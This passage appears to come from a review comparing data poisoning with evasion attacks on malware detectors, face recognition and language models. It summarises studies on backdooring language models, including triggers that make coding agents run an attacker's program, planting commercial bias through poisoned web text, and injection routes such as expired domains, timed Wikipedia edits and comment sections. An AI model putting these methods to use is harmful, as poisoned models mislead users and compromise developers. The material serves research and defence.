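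Much of the policy's advantage comes from being able to try again. A prepared file gets one attempt, and the policy outperforms it only after about three queries, so an attacker with only one attempt may do better with a prepared file.

Much of the policy's success also depends on its stock of harmless code. An attacker who chose additions at random from the same stock, and submitted at random times, succeeded 59.4% of the time through persistence and the quality of that stock. Replicant's learned strategy added about 19 percentage points to this. The best earlier attack designed for Android reached 65.2%, and the best of five earlier reinforcement-learning attacks, which the researchers adapted from Windows, came within about 6 percentage points of Replicant.

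Older detectors were easier to evade. The main tests used malware from the year after the detector's training data. The success rate rose to 89.4% with malware from two years after and 95.4% with malware from three years after. These figures include only malware that every detector had caught before it was modified.

McFadden and colleagues ran their attacks on lists of features, using the known effect of each piece of code. They tested only research detectors, not live commercial products. They used one collection of apps and a fixed stock of code, and they present their success rates as specific to both.

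The success of these attacks also depends on the detector. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) ran several existing attack programs on two large collections of Windows malware. They first tested EMBER, a widely used detector from 2018. After modification, 98.35% of the files it had originally caught in the first collection got past it, as did 92.20% in the second. But EMBER had caught only 42.1% of the first collection before modification, while its 2024 successor had caught 97.6%. The attack programs had relatively little success against the successor and against most of the ten leading antivirus products the researchers selected. Košťál and Jureček did not check whether the modified malware still worked, and they note that attack programs sometimes produce faulty files.

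### When the author would still choose poisoning

Poisoning is attractive to a malware author who has many files to get past the same detector. If the detector learns to treat a shared characteristic as harmless, every later file with that characteristic is more likely to get past it. Košťál and Jureček tested this by adding modified malware to the training data of an EMBER-style detector and labelling some or all of it benign. They measured how much other modified malware the detector missed.

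In the first collection, 26.1% of the malware got past the detector before any poisoning. When mislabelled samples made up 0.5% of the training data, this rose to 92.8%. The detector's F1 score on ordinary files stayed at 0.996, so routine testing would not have revealed the problem.

The files that got through were malware modified by the same programs that produced the poison. The experiment therefore combined poisoning with changes to the target and does not show that the poisoned detector would pass unmodified malware. The detector may have learned to associate traces of those programs with harmless software, in which case the traces worked somewhat like a backdoor trigger. The first collection also contained only 17 malware families, with many similar files. A detector trained on it caught 27.5% of the malware in the second collection, which suggests the detector had learned a narrow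 set of patterns.

In the second, more diverse collection, 72.9% of modified malware evaded detection even without poisoning, so there was less room for poisoning to raise the rate. The rate still rose when most of the poisoning samples had the wrong label.

The main result also depends on control of the labels. Košťál and Jureček labelled every poison sample "benign", to represent a case in which another classifier had mislabelled them all. When they labelled all the samples correctly, or mislabelled only 10%, the poison generally made the detector better at catching modified malware. In the first collection, the attack began to help the malware author when 20% of the samples had the wrong label. An author who releases modified malware and hopes for mislabelling could therefore train the detector to recognise it.

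Getting so many wrong labels from VirusTotal would be difficult. The ten files with added imports still drew at least 12 detections each, and the altered malware in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* drew more on average. A developer who labels new files with a single classifier would be easier to exploit. A malware author can also avoid needing wrong labels by making poison from harmless apps, as StingRay does, but that method prepares poison for only one target at a time.

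The author may also need poisoning if no working version of the malware scores below the detector's threshold, which is more likely when the detector spreads its weight over many features. Or the author may have lost control of the file, for example because copies are already on victims' computers and cannot update themselves. Poisoning can still change the detector's verdict on those copies.

An author who can change the file, but not enough to evade detection, can combine those changes with changes to the model. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Ji and colleagues, 2019) measured how well this combination works on image classifiers. Changing the image reduces what the paper calls fidelity, because the image looks less like the original, and changing the model reduces specificity, because the model makes errors on other images. On photographs of skin lesions, the classifier's confidence in the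 wrong label was about 0.25 after a limited change to the image alone, about 0.4 after a limited change to the model alone, and more than 0.8 after both.

A small change to the input also substantially reduced collateral damage. On traffic signs, poisoning caused almost 50% less collateral damage when the attacker also altered the image by 5% of the amount that evasion alone would need. Pang and colleagues assumed that the attacker retrains the model and gets the victim to adopt it, which is more control than a malware author gains by uploading files. They did not test malware, where the attacker cannot make such small, precise changes.

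### Effort, delay, reuse and reliability

For a single file, evasion usually takes less effort. Replicant needed 7.4 queries on average, while successful StingRay attacks on Drebin used an average of 77 poison samples, each of which had to reach the training set with the right label. Evasion's advantage shrinks as the number of files grows, because the attacker has to alter and test each one.

Evasion also works immediately, while a poisoner has to wait for the next retraining and may not know when it will happen or whether it will include the poisoned samples. But poisoning can keep working until someone finds those samples or fresh data outweighs them.

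Evasion strategies can also keep working for years. McFadden and colleagues tested fixed Replicant policies against detectors over three years. The policies succeeded 93.9% of the time against detectors that never changed, and 88.5% against detectors that received 400 newly labelled apps every month. They succeeded far less often when the developer also trained the detector on evasive samples.

An attacker can therefore reuse either attack. A learned policy can produce a new disguise for each file, and the attacker can also use it against another detector. A poisoned detector may accept many files with little further work, but the poison affects only detectors trained on the contaminated data. If that data comes from a shared source, the poison could affect several companies' detectors at once, whereas an evasion attacker has to get past each product separately. Success against one product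 is a poor predictor of success against the next. Košťál and Jureček cite an earlier attack program, AMG, that evaded EMBER 53.84% of the time but commercial antivirus products only 2.31% of the time on average.

Evasion is easier to check before release than poisoning. A malware author who has a copy of the detector can test each version of the file and discard the failures, while a poisoner usually has to rely on a surrogate until the real detector has retrained. Testing through a service such as VirusTotal is riskier, because it shares submitted files with antivirus companies, which may learn from each failed attempt. A malware author with one file and a private way to test it has little reason to choose poisoning.

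### Harmless files altered to look malicious

Evasion can also make a detector flag a harmless file as malware. Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, call a harmless file altered for this purpose an adversarial benign file. They adapted existing attack programs to push files towards the malware side of the detector's decision boundary, and applied them to programs from a clean installation of Windows 10.

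The tests covered eight combinations of attack program and detector, using two research detectors. The detectors flagged between 16% and 98% of the altered harmless files, depending on the combination. In three combinations, making harmless files look malicious worked better than making malware look harmless.

This attack doesn't help the rival firm. Like the others, it edits the file that the detector will classify, and the rival can edit only a copy of the competitor's app. Getting the copy flagged doesn't change how the detector classifies the original. The attack is more useful to someone who wants to discredit an antivirus product by spreading harmless files that set off false alarms.

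Altered copies can still help the rival as poison, as in label spoofing. Kozák and Jureček tested much less precise poisoning, which was meant to cause errors of any kind, so their experiment does not show whether a detector would block one chosen app. Altered files made up 10% of their training set of 30,000. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 83.88% of ordinary malware when the altered files were harmless programs and 86.07% when they were malware.

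## A face at a staffed checkpoint

A guard at a staffed security desk controls what the camera sees, so a person walking up to it has much less freedom to change the input than a malware author, who can keep rebuilding a file until it gets past the detector. Shafahi and colleagues give the desk as an example of a system that an attacker cannot evade but may still be able to poison, because the face-recognition model may have learned from photographs that a program collected from the web.

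### Who can change the face

Where there is no guard, a person can try to evade face recognition by changing their appearance, for instance with specially printed glasses or make-up. Shafahi and colleagues mention earlier research in which attackers designed accessories that made a system misidentify the wearer, but point out that many sensitive places do not let people wear them.

This kind of evasion also requires the person in front of the camera to cooperate. Suppose an attacker wants the system to mistake Bob, an employee, for Alice, whom the company has banned from the building. Bob has no reason to wear the attacker's glasses, so the attacker has to poison the training data instead, whether or not there is a guard.

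Glasses can also serve as the trigger for a backdoor. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) describe an attacker who poisons a face-recognition system and then wears a particular accessory to pass as someone else. They argue that an insider could easily slip a few poison samples, or a few tens, into the training set of a badge system that identifies people by face. According to *FoggySight* (2020), a paper on protecting photographs from face searches, Chen and colleagues showed that a specific pair of real glasses could act as the trigger. A guard can defeat this backdoor by asking people to take their glasses off. The backdoor would work against Bob only if he already wore glasses of that kind.

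### How feature collision works

Shafahi and colleagues attack an unaltered image with a clean-label method called feature collision. StingRay used a similar idea on photographs, but feature collision does not require the attacker to control how the victim groups images into training batches.

All the layers of a neural network except the last turn the pixels of an image x into a list of numerical features, f(x), and the last layer uses those features to choose a label. Two images that look completely different to a person can have almost the same features.

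The attacker picks a target image t, such as a photograph of Bob, and a base image b from the class that the model should wrongly choose, such as a photograph of Alice. The poison image p is the solution to

p = argmin ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where the minimum is over all possible images x. The first term is small when the network gives x nearly the same features as the target. The second is small when the pixels of x are close to those of the base image. The number β sets the balance between them, and a higher β makes the poison look more like the base. To find p, the attacker starts from the base image and alternates between two small steps. One moves the features towards the target's, and the other moves the pixels back towards the base.

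The attacker can then post the poison online and wait for a program to collect it. The poison looks like Alice, so a reviewer correctly labels it "Alice", but the network computes features for it that are almost the same as Bob's. When the victim retrains the last layer, the decision boundary has to move to put the poison on Alice's side, and the untouched photograph of Bob may end up on that side too.

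With two classes, the last layer computes a score s(x) = w·f(x) + c, where w is a list of weights and c is a constant. Suppose a positive score means "Alice". The scores of the poison and the target can differ by at most the length of w times the distance between their features:

s(t) ≥ s(p) − ‖w‖ ‖f(p) − f(t)‖

If retraining raises the poison's score above ‖w‖ ‖f(p) − f(t)‖, the target's score must also be positive. The closer f(p) is to f(t), the less room there is for a boundary between them.

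### When the victim retrains only the last layer

Developers with limited data often use a form of transfer learning in which they take a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset, keep most of it fixed, and train only a new last layer. Shafahi and colleagues tested their attack on such a network, which distinguished dogs from fish. Their experiments and the later ones on feature collision and its successors used photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects, and none took place at a checkpoint.

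The training set had 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish. The researchers added one poison image, retrained the last layer, and checked the label of one target. They did this for 1,099 different targets, and the attack succeeded every time. The poisoned models' median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%. Their accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%.

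The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image perfectly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn that an attacker cannot generally expect a 100% success rate. With more training images than weights, the layer might have to leave the poison on the wrong side of the boundary.

In an earlier attack on the same task, Koh and Liang (2017, *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*) used a formula that estimates how a small change to one training image would affect the model's error on a chosen test image. They changed the training image's pixels in the direction that increased the error, retrained the model, and repeated this 100 times. Altering one training image per target flipped the model's prediction for 335 of the 591 test images (57%) that it had originally classified correctly. Altering two flipped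 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

The comparison between 57% and 100% is not entirely fair. Koh and Liang allowed only changes small enough to disappear when the image was rounded to the usual 256 brightness levels. Shafahi and colleagues also achieved 100% when they limited changes to two levels per pixel, but that limit is still looser than Koh and Liang's. Shafahi and colleagues also added a new image to the training set, whereas Koh and Liang altered an existing one.

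### When the victim retrains the whole network

A single poison image no longer works if the victim retrains every layer. Feature collision exploits flaws in the early layers that give the poison the wrong features, and retraining those layers corrects the flaws. In Shafahi and colleagues' example, the network learned to give a poison frog the features of a frog, while the target aeroplane kept its aeroplane features.

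To keep the poison and the target together, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target into each base image (30% target, 70% base) and used many different base images. With about 50 poison images in a training set of 50,000, the attack made the network label a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. When they made all the poison from the same base image, the attack failed, because the network learned to recognise that image despite the changes.

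In successful attacks where only the last layer could change, its boundary rotated by an average of 23 degrees to include the poison. The boundary moved by only a fraction of a degree when every layer could change. Training instead changed the network's features, and the target's features moved into the wrong class along with the poison's.

The attack worked more often on unusual targets. It succeeded on 70% of the 50 aeroplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence, compared with 53% of randomly chosen aeroplanes. In all these experiments, the victim started from a network already trained on clean images, so the attacker had a good idea of which features the victim would use.

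### Networks trained from scratch

If a developer starts from random weights, the attacker has no finished network to copy. Huang and colleagues were the first to make clean-label poisoning work in this setting, using MetaPoison, which simulates the next two steps of training. With 1% of the training images poisoned, it succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the network and the classes. In their tests, feature collision never succeeded on networks trained from scratch.

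MetaPoison's images did not have the same features as the target, so the attack does not depend on a collision. With 0.5% of the training images poisoned, it also had a success rate of more than 15% against Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model on a customer's images without revealing how.

The main drawback of MetaPoison is the amount of computation it needs. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced gradient matching, which needs much less. A network learns through many small adjustments to its weights, and each training image pushes the weights in the direction given by its gradient. If the attacker could add the target to the training set with the wrong label, its gradient would push the weights towards the mistake the attacker wants. A clean-label attacker cannot do this, but can make correctly labelled images push the weights in the same direction.

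Let g_t be the gradient that the target would produce with the wrong label, and g_P the sum of the gradients of the poison images with their correct labels. The attacker makes small changes to the poison images to minimise

1 − cos(g_t, g_P)

which is zero when the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. Each ordinary training step on the poison then also makes the network more likely to mislabel the target.

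The attacker calculates these gradients on one trained network, using only the poison images and the target. Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor to poison ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Gradient matching took less than four hours. Changing 0.05% of the images by at most 8 brightness levels per pixel made a newly trained network mislabel the target 80% of the time.

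The researchers also compared the methods on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18, a common type of network. Gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, MetaPoison 42.5%, and feature collision 1.25%.

In their motivating example, an attacker wants a security scanner to classify the attacker's own bag as safe. Someone who packs the bag could also try evasion by changing or rearranging its contents. Gradient matching matters more to someone who wants the scanner to stop another traveller's bag.

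### How the attacks fare under common conditions

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that the success of many published attacks depended heavily on how researchers had tested them. Tom Goldstein, a co-author, had also worked on feature collision, MetaPoison and gradient matching.

The researchers first recreated the original test of feature collision with 50 poison images and a retrained network, using randomly chosen targets and classes. They then changed one condition at a time and ran 100 trials for each.

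| Change to the original test | Success of feature collision |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Standard training method, with randomly cropped and flipped images | 51% |
| Network first trained on a different dataset | 16% |
| Changes to the poison limited to 8 brightness levels per pixel | 7% |
| Target photograph flipped left to right | 7% |
| ResNet-18 in place of an older, smaller network | 4% |
| Victim's network differs from the attacker's | 4% |

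The original attack may also not have been clean-label. Without a limit on pixel changes, the method made one photograph of a cat unrecognisable, and a careful reviewer might have discarded the image.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested several attacks under the same rules, with 1% of the training images poisoned and the limit of 8 levels. On CIFAR-10, feature collision succeeded 22% of the time when the victim retrained only the last layer of a network the attacker knew, 7% when the attacker did not know the network, and 1.3% when the victim trained a network from scratch. Bullseye Polytope, a newer attack, arranges several poison images so that the target's features lie near the centre of theirs. It succeeded 85%, 8.5% and 2.3% of the time in the same three settings. Gradient matching, which the researchers tested only on networks trained from scratch, succeeded 26% of the time.

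The success rates behind the 26% average varied widely between networks. Gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18, the network the attacker had used to prepare the poison, but only 8% on VGG11, which has a different design. Geiping and colleagues raised the rate on VGG11 to 35% by preparing the poison on several designs at once. An attacker who doesn't know which network the victim uses can therefore partly compensate with more computation.

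The test with flipped photographs is especially relevant to a checkpoint because the attacker prepares the poison using an existing photograph of Bob, but the camera takes a new one each time he arrives. The researchers could not photograph the objects in CIFAR-10 again, so they flipped the pictures as a simple substitute. Koh and Liang's results were more encouraging for an attacker. They altered one training image using 30 photographs of the same dog in different poses and places, and this changed the predicted labels of 16 of them. But they optimised the image for those 30 photographs, so the result does not show how it would affect another photograph of the dog.

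The attacker also has to supply enough of the training images. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 categories and counted the sources of the first 100 results. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 images, depending on the category, so someone with a single website could poison only a small part of a category. A private person may have far fewer photographs online than a category such as dogs, so one website could supply a larger share of them.

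### Easy and hard targets

More recent research shows that the success of poisoning depends heavily on the choice of target. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes. The researchers tried to make networks misclassify each photograph as each of the nine other classes in turn, and trained eight new networks for each attempt. The attacker knew the clean training data, the type of network and the training method, and could poison 1% of the images.

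The attack's average success rate was 79%. It worked on all eight networks for 59% of the combinations of photograph and wrong label, and less than 40% of the time for 17% of them.

Xu and colleagues could often predict how hard an image would be to attack without running the attack. They trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often each test image was labelled correctly throughout training. Among aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 images labelled correctly most often and 94% of the time on the 50 labelled correctly least often. A finished model's confidence was a poor predictor, because the model could be very confident about an image it had often misclassified earlier in training.

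Some of the easy images hardly needed an attack, because a model trained on clean data already gave them the label the attacker wanted. This happened in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong label that the researchers tested across all ten classes. The prediction method also did not work consistently on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and fewer images of each.

An attacker who wants Bob misidentified cannot switch to an easier target. If faces behave like the CIFAR-10 images, a person the system recognises reliably from early in training would be harder to attack than one it often confuses with others. Xu and colleagues suggest that defenders use the scores to decide which items most need manual checks or certified defences, which guarantee a correct label as long as the amount of poison stays below a set limit.

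*SAGE* reports some of the latest tests of these attacks on CIFAR-10, using 500 poison images and three limits on pixel changes. Without a defence, feature collision succeeded in 15% to 35% of trials, gradient matching in 75% to 100%, and Bullseye Polytope in 95% to 100%. In the feature collision and Bullseye Polytope tests, the victim retrained only the last layer, and the attacker knew the rest of the network. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the results still show that the stronger attacks work well against an undefended model when the attacker knows enough about it.

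The paper's own defence compares every training image with 22 that an expert has checked: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. It removes images that resemble the poisons more than the clean ones. This reduced the success rate of all three attacks to 5% or less while discarding no more than 2% of the training data. But the defender must already have found two poison images, which is hard to do by eye. The paper cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poison images of this general kind.

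### From objects to faces

Face-recognition systems often do not retrain a last layer. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard design in which a fixed network turns each photograph into a list of features. The system compares a new face with its stored photographs and returns the name attached to the closest match.

Feature collision could in principle work on this design without retraining. If the system stored a picture labelled "Alice" whose features were close to Bob's, it might identify Bob as Alice. If it also stored genuine photographs of Bob, the poisoned picture's features would have to be closer than any of theirs to those of the camera's new picture. An outsider could not add the poison if the checkpoint stored only photographs taken by its own staff, even if the network had been trained on web images.

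Researchers have tested poisoning on face-recognition models, but mostly for people who want to hide their own identity. Huang and colleagues suggest that people could submit altered photographs of themselves so that a system later fails to recognise them, although they tested this only on images of birds and aeroplanes. Two free tools for faces, Fawkes and LowKey, make small changes to a user's photographs before the user posts them, so that a model trained on those photographs will not recognise the user in an unaltered picture taken by a stalker or a security camera.

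Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both tools on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each test, one person altered every photograph of themselves that the system learned from. An attacker who targets Bob has much less control, because Bob's genuine photographs remain in the data.

Even with this advantage, the protection did not last. A face-recognition model published in March 2021 defeated the version of Fawkes then available, from July 2020. A model based on OpenAI's CLIP, released in the same month as LowKey, defeated LowKey. The researchers also used the tools to alter photographs of other people, and trained a model to recognise faces despite the changes.

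They attribute this to the order in which the two sides act. Someone who poisons photographs must alter them before the developer trains the model, and cannot revise the changes once a program has collected the photographs. The developer can wait for a better model and apply it to the old photographs. With evasion, the developer commits to a model first, and the person in front of the camera can then choose a disguise to suit it.

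This is a serious problem for people who want lasting privacy, because their poison has to work against every future model. The attacker who wants Bob turned away may need the model to fail only once, on a particular day. The attacker can also keep the method secret, so the developer would have no public tool for generating training examples.

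## A language model trained on public text

Suppose a carmaker wants a chatbot to favour its cars whenever somebody asks how they compare with a competitor's. The target sample is a question that a stranger will type, perhaps months later, and the carmaker cannot edit it, so it cannot use evasion. For language models, evasion usually means a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around the model's safety training, and a jailbreak changes the answer only for the person who types it.

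A backdoor also fails unless the trigger reaches the stranger's prompt. Poisoning tied to a topic, such as car comparisons, or to a task, such as writing reviews, avoids this problem because the stranger's request supplies the topic or task. The carmaker still needs a way to get text into the training data, much of which comes from the public web.

### How outsiders' text reaches the model

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Many developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They extract the text from each page and automatically remove duplicates, foreign-language pages and poor writing. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers. In further post-training, they may teach it which of two answers people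 prefer, or reward it for completing tasks.

Anyone who can publish text on a page that a crawler visits may be able to influence pretraining. Later training stages are harder to reach. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) describes post-training data as usually private and curated. The main exceptions are examples that developers buy from contractors or download from public repositories.

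### Expired domains, Wikipedia and comment sections

Most early papers on poisoning simply assumed that the attacker could get samples into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) presents two ways an outsider could do this.

The first involves image datasets that consist of captions and web addresses, with each user downloading the images from those addresses. When a domain expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each have hundreds of millions of images. The researchers simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. A model trained on this copy gave a chosen image the wrong label 60% of the time, although the attacker could not change any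 captions.

The second attack matters more for language models. Developers train these models on snapshots of Wikipedia, which at the time of the study were made by copying articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before it was copied, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer reverted it minutes later. Using past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way. They made no edits, and they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker below that figure.

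They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the expired-domain attack. Six of the datasets now include cryptographic hashes, which let a downloader detect and discard changed images. The check also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly.

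Wikipedia is also a tiny part of a modern pretraining dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that it makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open dataset, compared with 97% for Common Crawl. They therefore studied whether an attacker could use the comment sections of ordinary websites.

They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a recent crawl. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with short poisoned questions and answers, then processed the pages with the tools used to build Dolma 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page would succeed is therefore

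0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset. Most of the failures are pages without comments, and an attacker who skipped those would need only about 6,300 pages, if the crawler visited all of them and none blocked the comment. Both numbers are probably too low, since Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites and could not measure defences against automated comments. Adverts did not work, because the crawler's saved text does not include them.

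Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In the same study, rewriting removed poison made of gibberish or repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the claims planted to change a model's beliefs. A carmaker's praise for its own cars would probably survive rewriting better than a strange trigger string.

### 250 documents and a trigger

Researchers used to measure the amount of poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that far less can be enough. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned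 documents through each model's training data.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise. To test this, they added the trigger to the end of 300 prompts and measured the perplexity of the output, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

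The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

The researchers found the same pattern when they taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the success rate.

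All of these attacks used a trigger, so they do not show that 250 documents would help the carmaker. A rare trigger is like an unusual word in the spam filter's training data. Clean text hardly ever contains it, so more clean text adds almost no evidence against the poison. But the web is full of car comparisons, and a larger training set will usually contain more of them, so the carmaker may need more poison as the dataset grows.

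Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that their largest model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and that writing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than, for example, stealing data.

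### When the amount of clean data matters

Later experiments found cases where the number of poison samples alone does not determine success. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data made the attack stronger. They fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B on lists of numbers. A copy of the model instructed to answer in German had written the poisoned lists in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German words.

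The model never answered in German after training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone. After training on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones, it answered in German to 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. The name and the number task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so those lists alone do not show which of the two goes with German. The clean lists contain the task without the name, so in the combined data the name predicts German better than the task does.

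Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model. The strength of the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constant a represents how strongly training resists linking German with the task, and c how strongly it resists linking German with the name. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the strength is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. With only 100 poisoned examples, the strength cannot exceed 0.06 however much clean data the developer adds. In the experiment, the model needed about 500 poisoned examples.

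The effect disappeared in all nine settings where the researchers removed the names, so an attacker without a trigger can't use it. For such an attacker, the percentage of poison in the training data may matter more. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made models favour a chosen subject without a trigger, and their success depended on the percentage of poison in the fine-tuning data, not the number of samples. General damage to a model's writing also increases with the percentage, following an approximate power law in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026).

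### Getting a trigger into somebody else's prompt

An attacker who uses a rare trigger has to put it where the model will read it, such as a web page the model opens while answering. The attacker may not need to deliver a trigger made of ordinary words, because some users will type it anyway.

Hu and colleagues compared rare and ordinary triggers on agents that carry out requests by running commands on the user's computer. The poison was meant to make an agent download and run the attacker's program. The rare trigger was a row of unusual punctuation marks. The ordinary one was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which could easily appear in a request from someone at that company. The paper calls both attacks backdoors, but the second is also targeted poisoning, like the attack on an app that already contains its developer's name.

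The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.1% poison in the pretraining data and clean data in all later stages. They gave each finished agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful on that prompt if the agent issued the malicious command at least once. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary trigger and 10.5% with the rare one. The attack worked just as well on file paths that had not appeared in the poison.

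The comparison isn't entirely even, because the file path was part of the user's task, while the punctuation appeared in an unrelated note attached to the task. This may have made it easier for the agent to connect the command with the path.

This attack also used far more poison than the one that produced gibberish. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the pretraining data contained about 500,000 poisoned documents. The researchers also did a single training run with only 2,500, and the rare trigger then worked on only 1.4% of prompts. Even 2,500 is ten times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, although here the model had to learn a more complicated behaviour and retain it through post-training. The researchers did not try the ordinary trigger with so few documents.

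It is still unclear how well post-training removes backdoors. In this experiment, training on people's preferences barely changed the success rate. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the same method with clean data deactivated a backdoor planted during instruction tuning. The studies planted different behaviours at different stages, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

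### Poisoning a topic without a trigger

Graf and colleagues ran an experiment very close to the carmaker's plan. They poisoned pretraining data with short questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They gave each model new questions about the same companies and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to an answer praising the favoured company or to the same answer with the names swapped. A model without a preference would score about 50%.

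The table shows the results for the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, averaged over the three pairs of companies.

| Stage | No poison | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| After instruction tuning | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |

The lowest poisoning rate is about 520,000 tokens, not much more than the 420,000 that produced gibberish in the earlier study. A similar amount of text can therefore shift a model's preferences without a trigger, but clean instruction tuning removed most of the shift. With only 20 test questions per pair of companies, the remaining two or three percentage points are weak evidence of a lasting effect. Smaller models kept more of the shift. At 0.1% poison, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, favoured the chosen company by 18.6 points more than a clean model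 before instruction tuning and by 7.4 points more afterwards.

An earlier result was better for the attacker. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which 0.1% poison had a measurable effect on a model's beliefs that lasted through post-training. The results may differ because the models or their post-training differed. Graf and colleagues tested only models much smaller than current commercial chatbots, and measured probabilities, not the recommendations a user would read.

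### Ten examples for one task

When instruction tuning is the last stage of training, poisoning it avoids the problem that later training may erase the effect. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They assumed that a developer downloads training examples from a public source without vetting them. The attacker wants the model to mention something specific, such as Guatemala or the year 1997, whenever a user asks for a particular kind of writing. The user's request contains no trigger.

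In the main test, the target task was writing a poem from a title. The researchers added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones covering 20 other tasks. They tried 16 versions of the poison on each model, varying what the attacker wanted mentioned, how often the poisoned poems mentioned it, and whether it was a fixed word or any member of a category. The average attack success rate was 38.8%. With the most effective version for each model, the rate exceeded 70% on 11 of the 12 models and reached 91.5% on one.

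On 50 other tasks, the poisoned models mentioned the chosen thing in an average of 0.47% of answers, and in no more than 6.6% for any one version of the attack. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by an average of one percentage point, so a developer who relied on such tests would probably not notice the attack.

In practice, the attack may need more poisoned samples than the figure of ten in 1,000 suggests. The clean data contained no examples of the target task, so every poem in the training set was poisoned. If a developer's data already included hundreds of ordinary poems, those poems would contradict the attacker's pattern.

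The attack's success also depended on the training method. It succeeded 43.1% of the time when the researchers used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, but only 4.7% when they updated all the model's weights. Sun and colleagues think that updating every weight dilutes the poison's influence. But they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning, which may account for part of the difference.

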